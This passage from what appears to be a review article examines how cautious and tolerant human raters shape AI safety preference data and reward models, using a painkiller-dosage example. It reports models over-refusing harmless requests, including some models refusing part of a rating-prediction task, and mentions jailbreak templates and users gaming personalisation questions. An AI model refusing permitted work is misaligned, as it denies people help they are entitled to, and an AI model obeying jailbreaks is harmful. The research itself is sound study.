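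Hate speech research offers a precedent for this method. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) combined the answers to ten questions about each online comment into one score, using a model with a term for each rater's severity. It also removed raters whose labels seemed to be of poor quality. The paper calls the severity term the rater's "perspective", while *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which reuses the data, calls it "severity bias". The calculation is the same, but only "bias" implies that the rater was wrong.

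Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested how subtraction affects a comparison of AI systems. Their 15 raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The raters gave each summary four scores from 1 to 7. Before correction, agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Most raters gave mostly high scores, which lowers kappa. Pairs of raters gave the same factual accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

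By raw average score, T5 ranked first among the language models, a model trained on human-written news summaries second, and a model trained with human feedback third. After correction for raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Severe raters had scored the larger of these two models, and one of those raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

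Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and their data concern the quality of summaries, not safety. The new ranking is uncertain for two other reasons. The larger human-feedback model had already moved up to second in a Rasch model with no rater terms, so correcting for raters explains only part of the change. They also fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. Unless something links the separate fits, each may have its own zero point, and this could account for part of the gap between two systems.

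### When accuracy weighting entrenches the majority

Accuracy weighting gives more influence to raters who are right more often. If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *a* is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). When there is no separate reference standard, the Dawid–Skene model and similar models estimate the right answers from the same raters' labels.

Suppose a pool rates 100 clearly harmful items, 100 clearly harmless ones and 100 borderline ones. Each rater labels 95% of the clear items correctly. Most raters are cautious, so the consensus label for every borderline item is "unsafe". Cautious raters match the consensus on 80% of borderline items and tolerant raters on 20%, so cautious raters appear to be 90% accurate overall and tolerant raters 70%. In a mostly tolerant pool, the consensus label for the borderline items would be "safe" and the two figures would swap.

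| Pool | Weight of a cautious rater | Weight of a tolerant rater | Flagged by two cautious, one tolerant | Flagged by one cautious, two tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cautious | 2.2 | 0.85 | 70% | 80% |
| Mostly tolerant | 0.85 | 2.2 | 20% | 30% |

In the mostly cautious pool, one cautious rater outvotes two tolerant ones, so the panel with one cautious member flags the item 80% of the time instead of 30%. In the other pool, the same three people would flag it 30% of the time. A full Dawid–Skene model raises the 80% to 87% because it treats a tolerant rater's "safe" as weak evidence.

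The weighting favours the majority's threshold here because accuracy is measured against the consensus and includes borderline items. A project can avoid this by measuring accuracy only on clear items, where both groups score 95% and get equal weights. If it scores borderline items against expert labels instead, the weights will favour raters who share the experts' threshold.

Accuracy weighting works well when there is a true answer. In simulations of sorting products into price categories, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points more labels than a majority vote when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. But there may be no true answer to whether a model should refuse a borderline question about painkillers.

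*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the method to preference data. It estimates how often each rater's choices match the inferred preferences and averages the results into a reliability score. It also drops comparisons it infers to be ties, so a pair on which cautious and tolerant raters split evenly could be left out of training.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. As the two groups disagreed on more items, five standard methods for combining ratings, including majority vote and Dawid–Skene, still recovered the majority's answers but got more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG, their alternative, infers a separate answer for each group and judges raters against their own group. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared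 with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that estimates how often each rater is guessing.

NUTMEG needs enough raters from each group. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's answers with five ratings per item, but when the minority made up 10%, it could not match that even with 15. With real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted groups' views of politeness better than models trained on other labels, but they were not significantly better at predicting views of offensiveness.

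To apply NUTMEG to differences in caution, a project would have to group raters by measured caution instead of demographics. It would then have one answer from cautious raters and another from tolerant ones, and would still have to choose between them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests weighting raters by how consistently they answer repeated items. On the borderline item in the panel example, raters in both groups would contradict themselves on 32% of repeats and so get equal weights. The repeats must include items near both groups' thresholds, because raters look more consistent on items far from their own threshold. Using the within-theme inconsistency ratio instead would be less neutral, since filtering by it reportedly flips 18.6% of majority labels.

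*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving more sensitive raters higher scores for quality on subjective tasks such as judging hate speech. Doing this with safety data would amount to choosing a cautious threshold, and a project should say so rather than call it quality control.

### Matching the panel to a population

Pollsters correct unrepresentative samples by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose half the target population is cautious, but two of a panel's three raters are. Each cautious rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.667, or 0.75, and the tolerant one gets 0.5/0.333, or 1.5. The weighted share of flags then averages 50%, as it would in the population. If the project takes a weighted vote and breaks ties at random, this panel flags the item 45% of the time, and a panel with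 one cautious rater and two tolerant ones flags it 55% of the time. Weighting can't help a panel of three cautious raters, because it has no tolerant rater to count more heavily.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,000 tweets and simulated raters. The researchers started with the share of real people who had called each tweet offensive, then created tolerant raters who were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely to do so and cautious raters who were more likely by the same amount. In the unbalanced data, two-thirds of the labels for each tweet came from tolerant raters. The researchers corrected this by counting each cautious label twice, then trained classifiers on the balanced, unbalanced and corrected data.

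With the unbalanced data, the classifiers' predicted probabilities moved further from the true share of flags as the difference between the two groups grew. With the corrected data, they stayed about as close to it as with the balanced data. F1, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no labels, hardly differed between the datasets, so a project that checked only F1 would not have noticed the problem. Correction did not clearly help for hate speech, which few of the real raters had reported, although there were signs of improvement on tweets that 40–60% of people had flagged.

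In this simulation the researchers knew which group each rater belonged to, and the groups accounted for all the systematic differences between raters. Real projects usually know only basic demographics such as age, gender and education. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Such weighting would probably also do little to correct for caution, which demographics predict poorly. A better approach might be to give a representative sample of the population a short test of borderline items, then weight the project's raters to match the distribution of caution in that sample.

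Unequal weights also make the result less precise. The usual measure is Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the three raters with weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5 count as 2.7 raters. Nine cautious raters and one tolerant rater, weighted to represent an evenly divided population, count as 3.6 because the tolerant rater has half the total weight.

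The project must also decide which population to match. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI, weighted its sample to AI users because matching the general public would have added bias. That suits a survey of users' opinions, but a dangerous answer can also hurt people who never use the system, which is a reason to include them in the target population. The choice affects the labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that changing the composition of a jury of raters altered 14% of toxicity verdicts.

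### Removing raters

Many projects remove raters who disagree too often with the others. If the project breaks ties at random, removing the tolerant rater from the panel with two cautious raters raises the chance of a flag from 70% to 80%, and removing the cautious rater from the panel with only one lowers it from 30% to 20%. If a mostly cautious project removes all its tolerant raters, every remaining panel will flag the item 90% of the time. The raters will also agree more often, which the project may mistake for better data.

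*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of finding bad raters on DICES-350, with the 19 raters whom the DICES team had dropped included. MACE and a filter based on average agreement did slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than about 10% of raters, and they did best at 2–4%. The third method, CrowdTruth, also based on agreement, soon did worse than removing nobody. In a survey of crowdworkers' opinions, no method beat removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters this way, because beyond that the average labels move away from those of the genuine raters.

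Most of the bad raters were hard to tell from the others, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other raters fairly often. A filter based on agreement may therefore keep a person who clicks "no" on every safety question and remove a careful rater who is unusually cautious.

This pattern may be partly circular, since the DICES team had dropped some raters for giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as time spent on each item and questions with known answers.

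### How many raters are enough?

Larger panels reduce the effect of chance. In a simulation with the DICES-350 raters, average reliability rose from 62% for teams of three to 69% for teams of eight and 70% for teams of ten. Only two of the 12 team compositions reached 70%, one with eight people and one with ten. The larger teams were also more racially mixed, so the simulation can't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. Reliability was calculated from pairs of raters, and average agreement between pairs shouldn't rise merely because a team is larger, so some of the gain probably came from the teams' composition.

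A reliable panel can still have the wrong threshold. In the earlier example, the chance that a plain majority would flag the item rose from 70% to 90% when the panel grew from three raters to 27 and two-thirds of them were still cautious. The larger panel's verdicts would be more consistent, but they would also reflect the cautious majority more strongly.

Raters also affect how many ratings a project needs to tell two AI systems apart. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to simulate a human reference panel and two systems. System A behaved like the panel. The researchers made system B the same way but randomly changed a share of its responses, so a good test should favour A.

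They ran the test in two ways. In the first, they drew new raters for every item, as if a rater's habits never affected more than one item. In the second, they used the same randomly drawn raters for every item, so a cautious rater affected all the items. These are two of the results for DICES-350 when 30% of B's responses were changed.

| Measure | Total ratings | *p*, new raters for each item | *p*, same raters throughout |
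|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common label | 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| Average error in the distribution of labels | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.032 |

Tests that ignored who gave each rating overstated the evidence for a difference between systems, especially when the systems were similar. With 20% of responses changed, label accuracy appeared to distinguish the systems with 25,000 ratings when the test ignored raters' habits, but could not distinguish them even with 50,000 when the test accounted for those habits.

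When the same raters rated every item, the smallest successful tests on DICES used 40 to 100 raters per item, compared with the usual three to five. These figures are approximate because Pandita and colleagues tried only certain panel sizes and reported the one with the lowest *p*-value. In a dataset of toxic comments, one rater per item was often best for measures based on the most common label. Because the study used human ratings as the reference standard, it can show how repeatable a comparison is but not whether the raters were too cautious.

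### Flipped labels or real disagreement?

Some training methods try to correct preference data without knowing who made each choice. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat recorded choices as true preferences that distraction, tampering or some other outside cause has sometimes reversed. If *p* is the probability that people truly prefer the recorded winner and ε is the probability of a reversal, then

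$$P(\text{recorded choice}) = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

Their method, FA-DPO, adds this formula to direct preference optimization. It estimates ε separately for each pair, from features such as the length of the answers, how predictable they are to the language model, and the gap between their scores. If ε is zero, training proceeds as usual. At 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 training favours the answer recorded as worse.

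Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by reversing some labels in existing datasets. The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, correctly ranked held-out answers from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Best of four other methods | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

These gains are large, but the researchers created the reversals with a logistic model of the answers' features, and FA-DPO uses another logistic model to detect them. This similarity probably helped. The test also had known correct labels, which may not exist when raters disagree over risk.

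In the painkiller example, when 70% of raters are cautious, about 41% of recorded choices favour answering. The difficulty is that three very different situations would produce that figure.

| True preference for answering | Labels reversed | Recorded choices for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0% | 41% |
| 20% | 35% | 41% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% |

The choices on a single pair can't distinguish a rater's error from a sincere tolerance of risk, so a method needs further assumptions. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives every comparison its own reliability weight, assumes that most comparisons are reliable and treats the minority that doesn't fit as suspect. If most raters are cautious, that minority will include many of the tolerant raters' sincere choices.

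Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in the position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should preserve genuine disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They say error alone explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found in preference data. They ask developers to publish individual raters' choices and weight raters to match a population. When a system must give one answer, they suggest recording the dissent alongside it, as courts do.

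In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement among raters without identifying them. They train a set of reward functions so that, for each pair of answers, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the painkiller example, about 41% of the functions would score answering higher.

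Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling rater disagreement when training models on the study's toxicity ratings. The numbers compare each trained model's text with an untuned model's, and lower numbers mean less toxic text.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
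| Full consensus | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked only slightly better than averaging them, so most of the benefit may come from preserving how divided the raters were. The amount of training data may also have differed, particularly if requiring full consensus left few usable items. Lower toxicity doesn't show that the threshold was right, because refusals are rarely toxic.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a dataset fits the assumption that each item has one true label or the assumption that each rater has their own true label for it. The result would help a project decide whether to correct a cautious rater's extra flags. Chew and colleagues tried the test on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, where a correct answer is easier to define than in safety data.

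People who want to preserve disagreement may not want to preserve all of it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should first set a floor of non-negotiable objectives, even though this excludes many preferences people hold. Such a floor could require that an AI system never help someone plan an overdose, whatever its raters think, but it would not settle whether to tell an anonymous user the daily limit for a painkiller, the kind of question on which cautious and tolerant raters disagree.

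## Reward models that take account of who the rater is

A developer can record who made each choice and let the reward model learn how raters differ in caution, instead of correcting the ratings for those differences. As the painkiller example showed, an ordinary reward model gives each response one score for all raters, and that score may match no rater's preferences.

### What happens when the model can't see the rater

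Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other answers:

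$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a model that can learn any scores.

This rule can rank one answer above another that most raters prefer. For example, the painkiller question could get three replies: a refusal, the full answer with its warnings, and a careless answer that gives the dose without warnings. Suppose each rater always chooses according to these rankings.

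| Rank | Cautious raters (60%) | Tolerant raters (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Refusal | Full answer |
| Middle | Full answer | Careless answer |
| Worst | Careless answer | Refusal |

The refusal beats each of the other two answers 60% of the time. The full answer beats the refusal only 40% of the time but always beats the careless answer, so it wins 70% of the time on average. The reward model therefore scores the full answer about 0.3 points above the refusal, although 60% of raters prefer the refusal. If the project had compared only those two, the refusal would have led by 0.4 points, so including the careless answer, which nobody ranks first, reversed the result.

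Cautious raters could reverse the result again by misreporting their preferences. If they claimed to prefer the careless answer to the full one, the full answer's average would fall to 40% and the refusal would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known for giving voters this incentive.

The Borda count also gives little weight to strong feelings. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly well-off users who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. The researchers add that giving extreme preferences more weight could also be dangerous.

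Preference learning ranks answers by their average value to raters if raters' deviations from that average have the same distribution for every answer. Differences in caution don't meet this condition, because cautious and tolerant raters agree about harmless answers but disagree about risky ones.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the penalty for a recorded choice of *a* over *b* is

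$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. When raters split over an answer, a large σ lowers the penalty. Another version assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced scores. Neither version needs rater IDs.

The researchers measure hidden context with *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The bell-curve version gave an *r*² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure revealed that raters were applying different standards, even though the model had no record of which standard applied to which pair.

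They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. The distributional model in the table is the version with evenly spaced scores.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
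| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the first percentile of their scores, close to the worst plausible score, made the model much less likely to prefer harmful replies. But the test didn't include harmless requests that sound alarming, where the same rule could cause over-refusal. For the painkiller question, tolerant raters scored the answer one point above the refusal and cautious raters scored it one point below. With a bell curve fitted to those scores and the refusal fixed at zero, the answer's first percentile stays below the refusal until about 96% of raters are tolerant, so a small cautious minority can decide the ranking.

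### A separate output for each rater

A distributional model can detect that raters disagree but not who disagrees. With rater IDs, a model can also learn each person's pattern. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this for hate speech:

1. A language model, BERT, converts a post into 768 numbers. All raters share this part.
2. A separate final layer for each rater converts those numbers into the probability that this rater would call the post hateful.
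3. Training adds up the prediction errors for whichever labels exist. If three raters labelled a post, it updates their three layers and the shared part.
4. To reach one verdict, the model takes a majority vote among its predicted labels.

The main dataset had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab and 18 raters, who each labelled about 4,800 posts on average. The model matched the raters' majority vote slightly better than one trained directly on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3.

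The two models differed more in how often they flagged posts. The published precision and recall imply that the model trained on majority labels flagged about 39% more posts than the majority of raters did, while the model with separate outputs flagged about 2% more. In 58% of their disagreements, only the majority-label model flagged the post, and the majority of raters had found it harmless. Most of these posts contained words such as slurs or the names of social groups. Flagging them resembles the over-refusal of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

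This design needs many labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, with 82 raters, it beat the ordinary model for only two of six emotions. Six raters had fewer than 100 training labels, and some had no examples of a particular emotion, so their layers had no data for learning that emotion. Among the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, it beat the ordinary model for four of the six, though the results still overlapped.

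*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this burden by grouping raters who agree with each other and training one output per group. On several subjective language tasks, this worked better than majority labels or one output per rater. For chatbot safety, the closest equivalent is the rule sets that Oesterling and colleagues fitted to individual DICES raters, using 350 labels per rater.

### Choosing a jury of modelled raters

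If a model can predict how individual raters would score an item, a developer can choose which raters' predicted scores to use. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for this using 107,620 online comments and 17,280 raters, each of whom had scored at least 20 comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4.

Their model receives the comment, the rater's ID, and the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. It converts each input into a list of numbers and combines them in a network designed for recommendation systems to predict the rater's score. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

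To judge a new comment, the developer describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score, averages the scores within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

| Information used | Average error in predicting one rater's score |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
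| Comment, groups and rater's ID | 0.61 |

Demographic groups account for less than a third of the improvement, which fits the earlier finding that most differences in caution lie within groups. The full model's error also varied less between groups. It was 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the comment-only model.

Gordon and colleagues asked content moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries the researchers analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data and changed 14% of the classifications.

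A safety project could choose jurors by their measured caution instead of their demographics. In Gordon and colleagues' system, a comment counts as toxic when the jury's average score exceeds 1. If cautious raters would score a borderline item 3 and tolerant raters would score it 0, a jury of twelve with four cautious members averages exactly 1, and the item passes. Replacing one tolerant member with a fifth cautious one reverses the verdict. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows a developer how much the decision depends on the mix of raters.

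A jury of predicted raters needs to be checked against each demographic group as well as the whole pool, because good predictions for the pool don't guarantee good predictions for every group in it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human raters. On DICES-350, four models passed when compared with the whole pool, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed for Latinx raters.

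### Inferring preferences from a few choices

Separate outputs and juries both require training on each rater's own labels. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead trained a model to infer a new person's preferences from a handful of choices:

1. An encoder reads several choices by one person and produces a bell curve over a list of numbers, *z*, which represents that person's preferences.
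2. The reward model receives an answer together with a *z* drawn from this curve, and gives the answer a score.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into the probability of a choice.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and reward model together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{person's choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation rises as predictions improve. The KL term penalises the encoder for moving *z* away from its starting distribution, *p*(*z*), so a move improves the objective only if it raises the expectation by more than the penalty.

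A few choices can be enough to infer how cautious a rater is. Suppose a rater's harm weight *z* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, where 3 means cautious. Each time the rater prefers the refusal to the painkiller answer, the odds that they are cautious rise by a factor of 0.731/0.269, or 2.7. Each time they prefer the answer, the odds fall by the same factor. Choices between equally risky answers don't change the odds. After four refusals in a row, the rater is 98% likely to be cautious, and after three refusals and one answer, 88% likely.

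Real people have many levels of caution, not just two. Eight safe-or-unsafe ratings of borderline items would measure an average rater's caution with a standard error of about 0.7 logits. That is about half the standard deviation in Homan and colleagues' pool, so eight ratings would distinguish very cautious people from very tolerant ones, but not people with similar levels of caution.

Poddar and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people. In one dataset, some of them always chose the more helpful answer and others always chose the more honest one. Given 2 to 8 choices, a reward model built on Llama 2 predicted new choices correctly 76% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers had removed pairs on which everyone agreed, so the ordinary model could hardly do better than chance. With four kinds of simulated people and a smaller language model,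 the figures were 61% and 53%.

They also found that learned scores can be spread much more widely for one person than for another, because choices don't determine the scale of the scores. This would affect refusals, because if one user's score gaps are twice as large as another's, training with the same KL coefficient pushes the system twice as hard toward complying or refusing for that user. To fix this, they replace each score with the probability that the answer would beat others in the dataset, which always lies between 0 and 1.

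In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) adapted the approach to safety. They assume that people have different goals but share a large penalty for anything unsafe. If the penalty is large enough, everybody prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one, and even an ordinary reward model learns this. But this model also learns the majority's personal goals. When most of the data came from people who wanted a simulated robot to move slowly, the model overrated slow movement.

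To avoid this, Lin and Brown learned a set of skills from the crowd's choices and trained a controller to combine them for new tasks. This greatly reduced safety violations in simulated control tasks, and they also tried it on a small task resembling language generation. But they assume that raters agree about what is safe. Tolerant and cautious raters don't both place a large penalty on answering the painkiller question, so the method would have no common rule to recover.

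### Predicting individual harm ratings

Li and colleagues tested personalisation on real harm ratings. For each of the 100 raters in PluriHarms, they gave a model the person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. For comparison, they gave it the pool's average ratings of the 100 requests. They used three methods:

- **Examples:** the prompt contains the rated requests themselves.
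- **Value profile:** GPT-4.1 summarises the ratings as a list of values, then predicts new ratings from the list.
- **Fitted weights:** SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model, identifies a request's possible harms and benefits, and the researchers fit the weight of each one to the ratings.

The table gives the average error in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model and method | Using the pool's averages | Using the person's own ratings |
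|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, examples | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5, examples | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4.1, value profile | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted weights | 36.1 | 31.1 |

GPT-4.1's error was 26.3 points without any ratings, so the pool's averages hardly helped. A person's own ratings reduced the error by about a quarter. Value profiles helped less than examples, which suggests that a written summary of someone's values loses information about how they judge particular requests. Some models refused part of the task even though it asked only for a predicted score, and Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the time.

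An error of almost 20 points is still large for borderline requests. For example, a person might rate a request 65 when anything above 50 counts as unsafe. If errors follow a bell curve around the true score, the personalised prediction would wrongly class that request as safe about 27% of the time, compared with about 32% for a prediction based on the pool's averages.

Better models may not be able to close the whole gap, because people's ratings are unstable, as their scores for reworded requests showed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that raters may lack the expertise to judge technical dangers and react to surface wording instead. A model of such a rater would partly learn which words caught the rater's attention.

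The improvement may also have a simpler explanation than personal values. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding one fixed amount per rater to a toxicity model's predictions made them far more accurate. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with this adjustment. If it accounts for most of the gain, one caution parameter per person would work almost as well as 100 examples.

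Few users would supply 100 examples, given that the full PluriHarms session took a median of 65 minutes. Fewer examples can still help. With 10 or 20, choosing the rated requests most similar to the new one worked better than choosing at random, but this advantage had disappeared by 50.

### Adapting to each user or fixing one harm weight

A developer can use a model of individual preferences to adapt refusals to each user, so that a tolerant user gets an answer to the painkiller question and a cautious user gets a refusal. Alternatively, the developer can model raters only during training and then apply one harm weight for everybody, which could make refusals more uniform.

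The painkiller question, judged by two raters, illustrates how a fixed weight works. Answering it adds 2 units of helpfulness and 1 unit of risk compared with refusing.

1. From many other pairs, the project estimates a harm weight of 1 for the tolerant rater and 3 for the cautious one.
2. The tolerant rater's choices on this request imply a lead for answering of 2 − 1 = +1. The cautious rater's imply 2 − 3 = −1.
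3. An ordinary reward model learns +1, −1 or something in between, depending on how often each rater judged the request.
4. A model with rater terms explains both raters' choices with the same helpfulness and risk scores. The developer then inserts a chosen harm weight, such as 1.8, which gives a lead of 2 − 1.8 = +0.2.

The table shows how often the trained system would answer, with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds.

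| Reward model | Lead for answering | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, judged only by the tolerant rater | +1 | Over 99% |
| Ordinary, judged only by the cautious rater | −1 | Under 1% |
| Ordinary, judged equally by both | 0 | 50% |
| Fixed harm weight of 1.8 | +0.2 | 88% |
| Fixed harm weight of 2.2 | −0.2 | 12% |

With a fixed weight, whether the system answers a request no longer depends on who judged it. In the earlier example with unbalanced medical and cybersecurity teams, a fixed weight of 1.8 would make the system answer 88% of requests in each field.

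However, the developer can't tell from raters' choices alone what a weight of 1.8 means. If answering added 4 units of helpfulness instead of 2, and the raters' weights were 3 and 5, their leads would still be +1 and −1. Making the same change to every pair wouldn't affect any of the predicted choices, but a fixed weight of 1.8 would now give a lead of 2.2 instead of 0.2.

*BA-DPO* (2026), which adds a bias term for each rater to direct preference optimization, similarly proves that the trained system can learn the raters' average bias as if it were part of the answers' quality. The system can't learn individual deviations from that average, because it never sees who the rater was. Modelling raters can therefore remove the differences between them but leave their average caution in the system. To avoid this, a project needs separate measurements of helpfulness and risk. Otherwise it can only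 define the weight on risk relative to its raters, for example as their average.

No published study appears to have taken a fixed harm weight from a model of a chat system's raters, trained the system with it, and tested whether refusals became more uniform. Even if the method works, it will correct only differences in how raters weigh risk. If the model overestimates the risk of a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, the system may still refuse it.

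### Obstacles in practice

Most projects don't have suitable data for these reward models. Xu, Santosh and Plank report that major public preference datasets use a single rater per item or publish only a combined label. HelpSteer2 first included only average scores, and the individual scores were added later. The reward model designs differ in how much data they need from each rater.

| Design | Data per rater in the main test | Adding a new person |
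|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | About 4,800 labels on average | Train a new output layer |
| Jury learning | At least 20 ratings | Train on the new person's ratings, or rely on their groups |
| Inference from choices | 2 to 8 choices by a simulated person | Run the trained encoder on the new choices |

A fixed harm weight is less demanding than a personalised system because it requires estimates only for the people who rated the training data, not for every user.

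Demographic information predicts individuals' caution poorly, but developers may be tempted to use it to fill this gap. A system that refused more of one group's questions on this basis would be stereotyping its users. Li and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to profile people.

Individual data raises privacy problems. Poddar and colleagues' method requires no demographic details, but someone's choices between responses about drugs, sex or self-harm can reveal more than their age. Raters lose privacy too, because the jury-learning interface lets a developer see a juror's background information and past ratings. With a fixed weight, the deployed system needs no preference data from users, and the project can delete rater IDs after training.

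Personalisation can help users, since a nurse may need details about doses that somebody recovering from an addiction would rather not see. But a person seeking dangerous help can give tolerant answers to the setup questions. In the two-weight example, four such answers would raise the system's estimated probability that this user has the low harm weight to 98%. Even sincere answers don't solve the problem, because the user may be the person at risk or may intend to harm someone else. A developer could limit how far users can lower the harm weight, or let them only raise it.

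Someone also has to choose that limit, or the single weight for everyone. Using the rater pool's average leaves the decision to whoever the project recruited. Experts may be stricter than the public, as the DICES specialists were, and a representative sample requires a decision about whom it should represent. The choice has large consequences near the tipping point, as the difference between weights of 1.8 and 2.2 showed. But a developer can publish the chosen weight, as it would a written policy, with examples of what the system will answer and refuse, so that people outside the company can challenge it.

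## When the raters are language models

Collecting judgments from people is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models produce safety preference data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model released that December, describes one recipe:

1. Collect prompts from public datasets. Some are harmful, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and others are safe.
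2. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is a safe response. The rejected one is an unsafe response, obtained either with a jailbreak template or by asking directly and keeping answers that a content-safety classifier flags.
3. For a safe prompt, the chosen answer is an ordinary reply that the classifier passes. The rejected one is a refusal, produced with a template that makes the model refuse.
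4. Five open models generate candidates, and the software randomly picks one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt.

NVIDIA trained a reward model on these pairs and general preference data. The reward model was a large language model that reasoned about two answers before scoring them.

The template refusals add comparisons in which a harmless request comes with a low-rated refusal, and OpenAI's first safety dataset had too few of these. Because refusals rank above the other response on harmful prompts and below it on safe ones, a reward model can't do well by rewarding apologies regardless of the prompt.

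### Where the threshold sits

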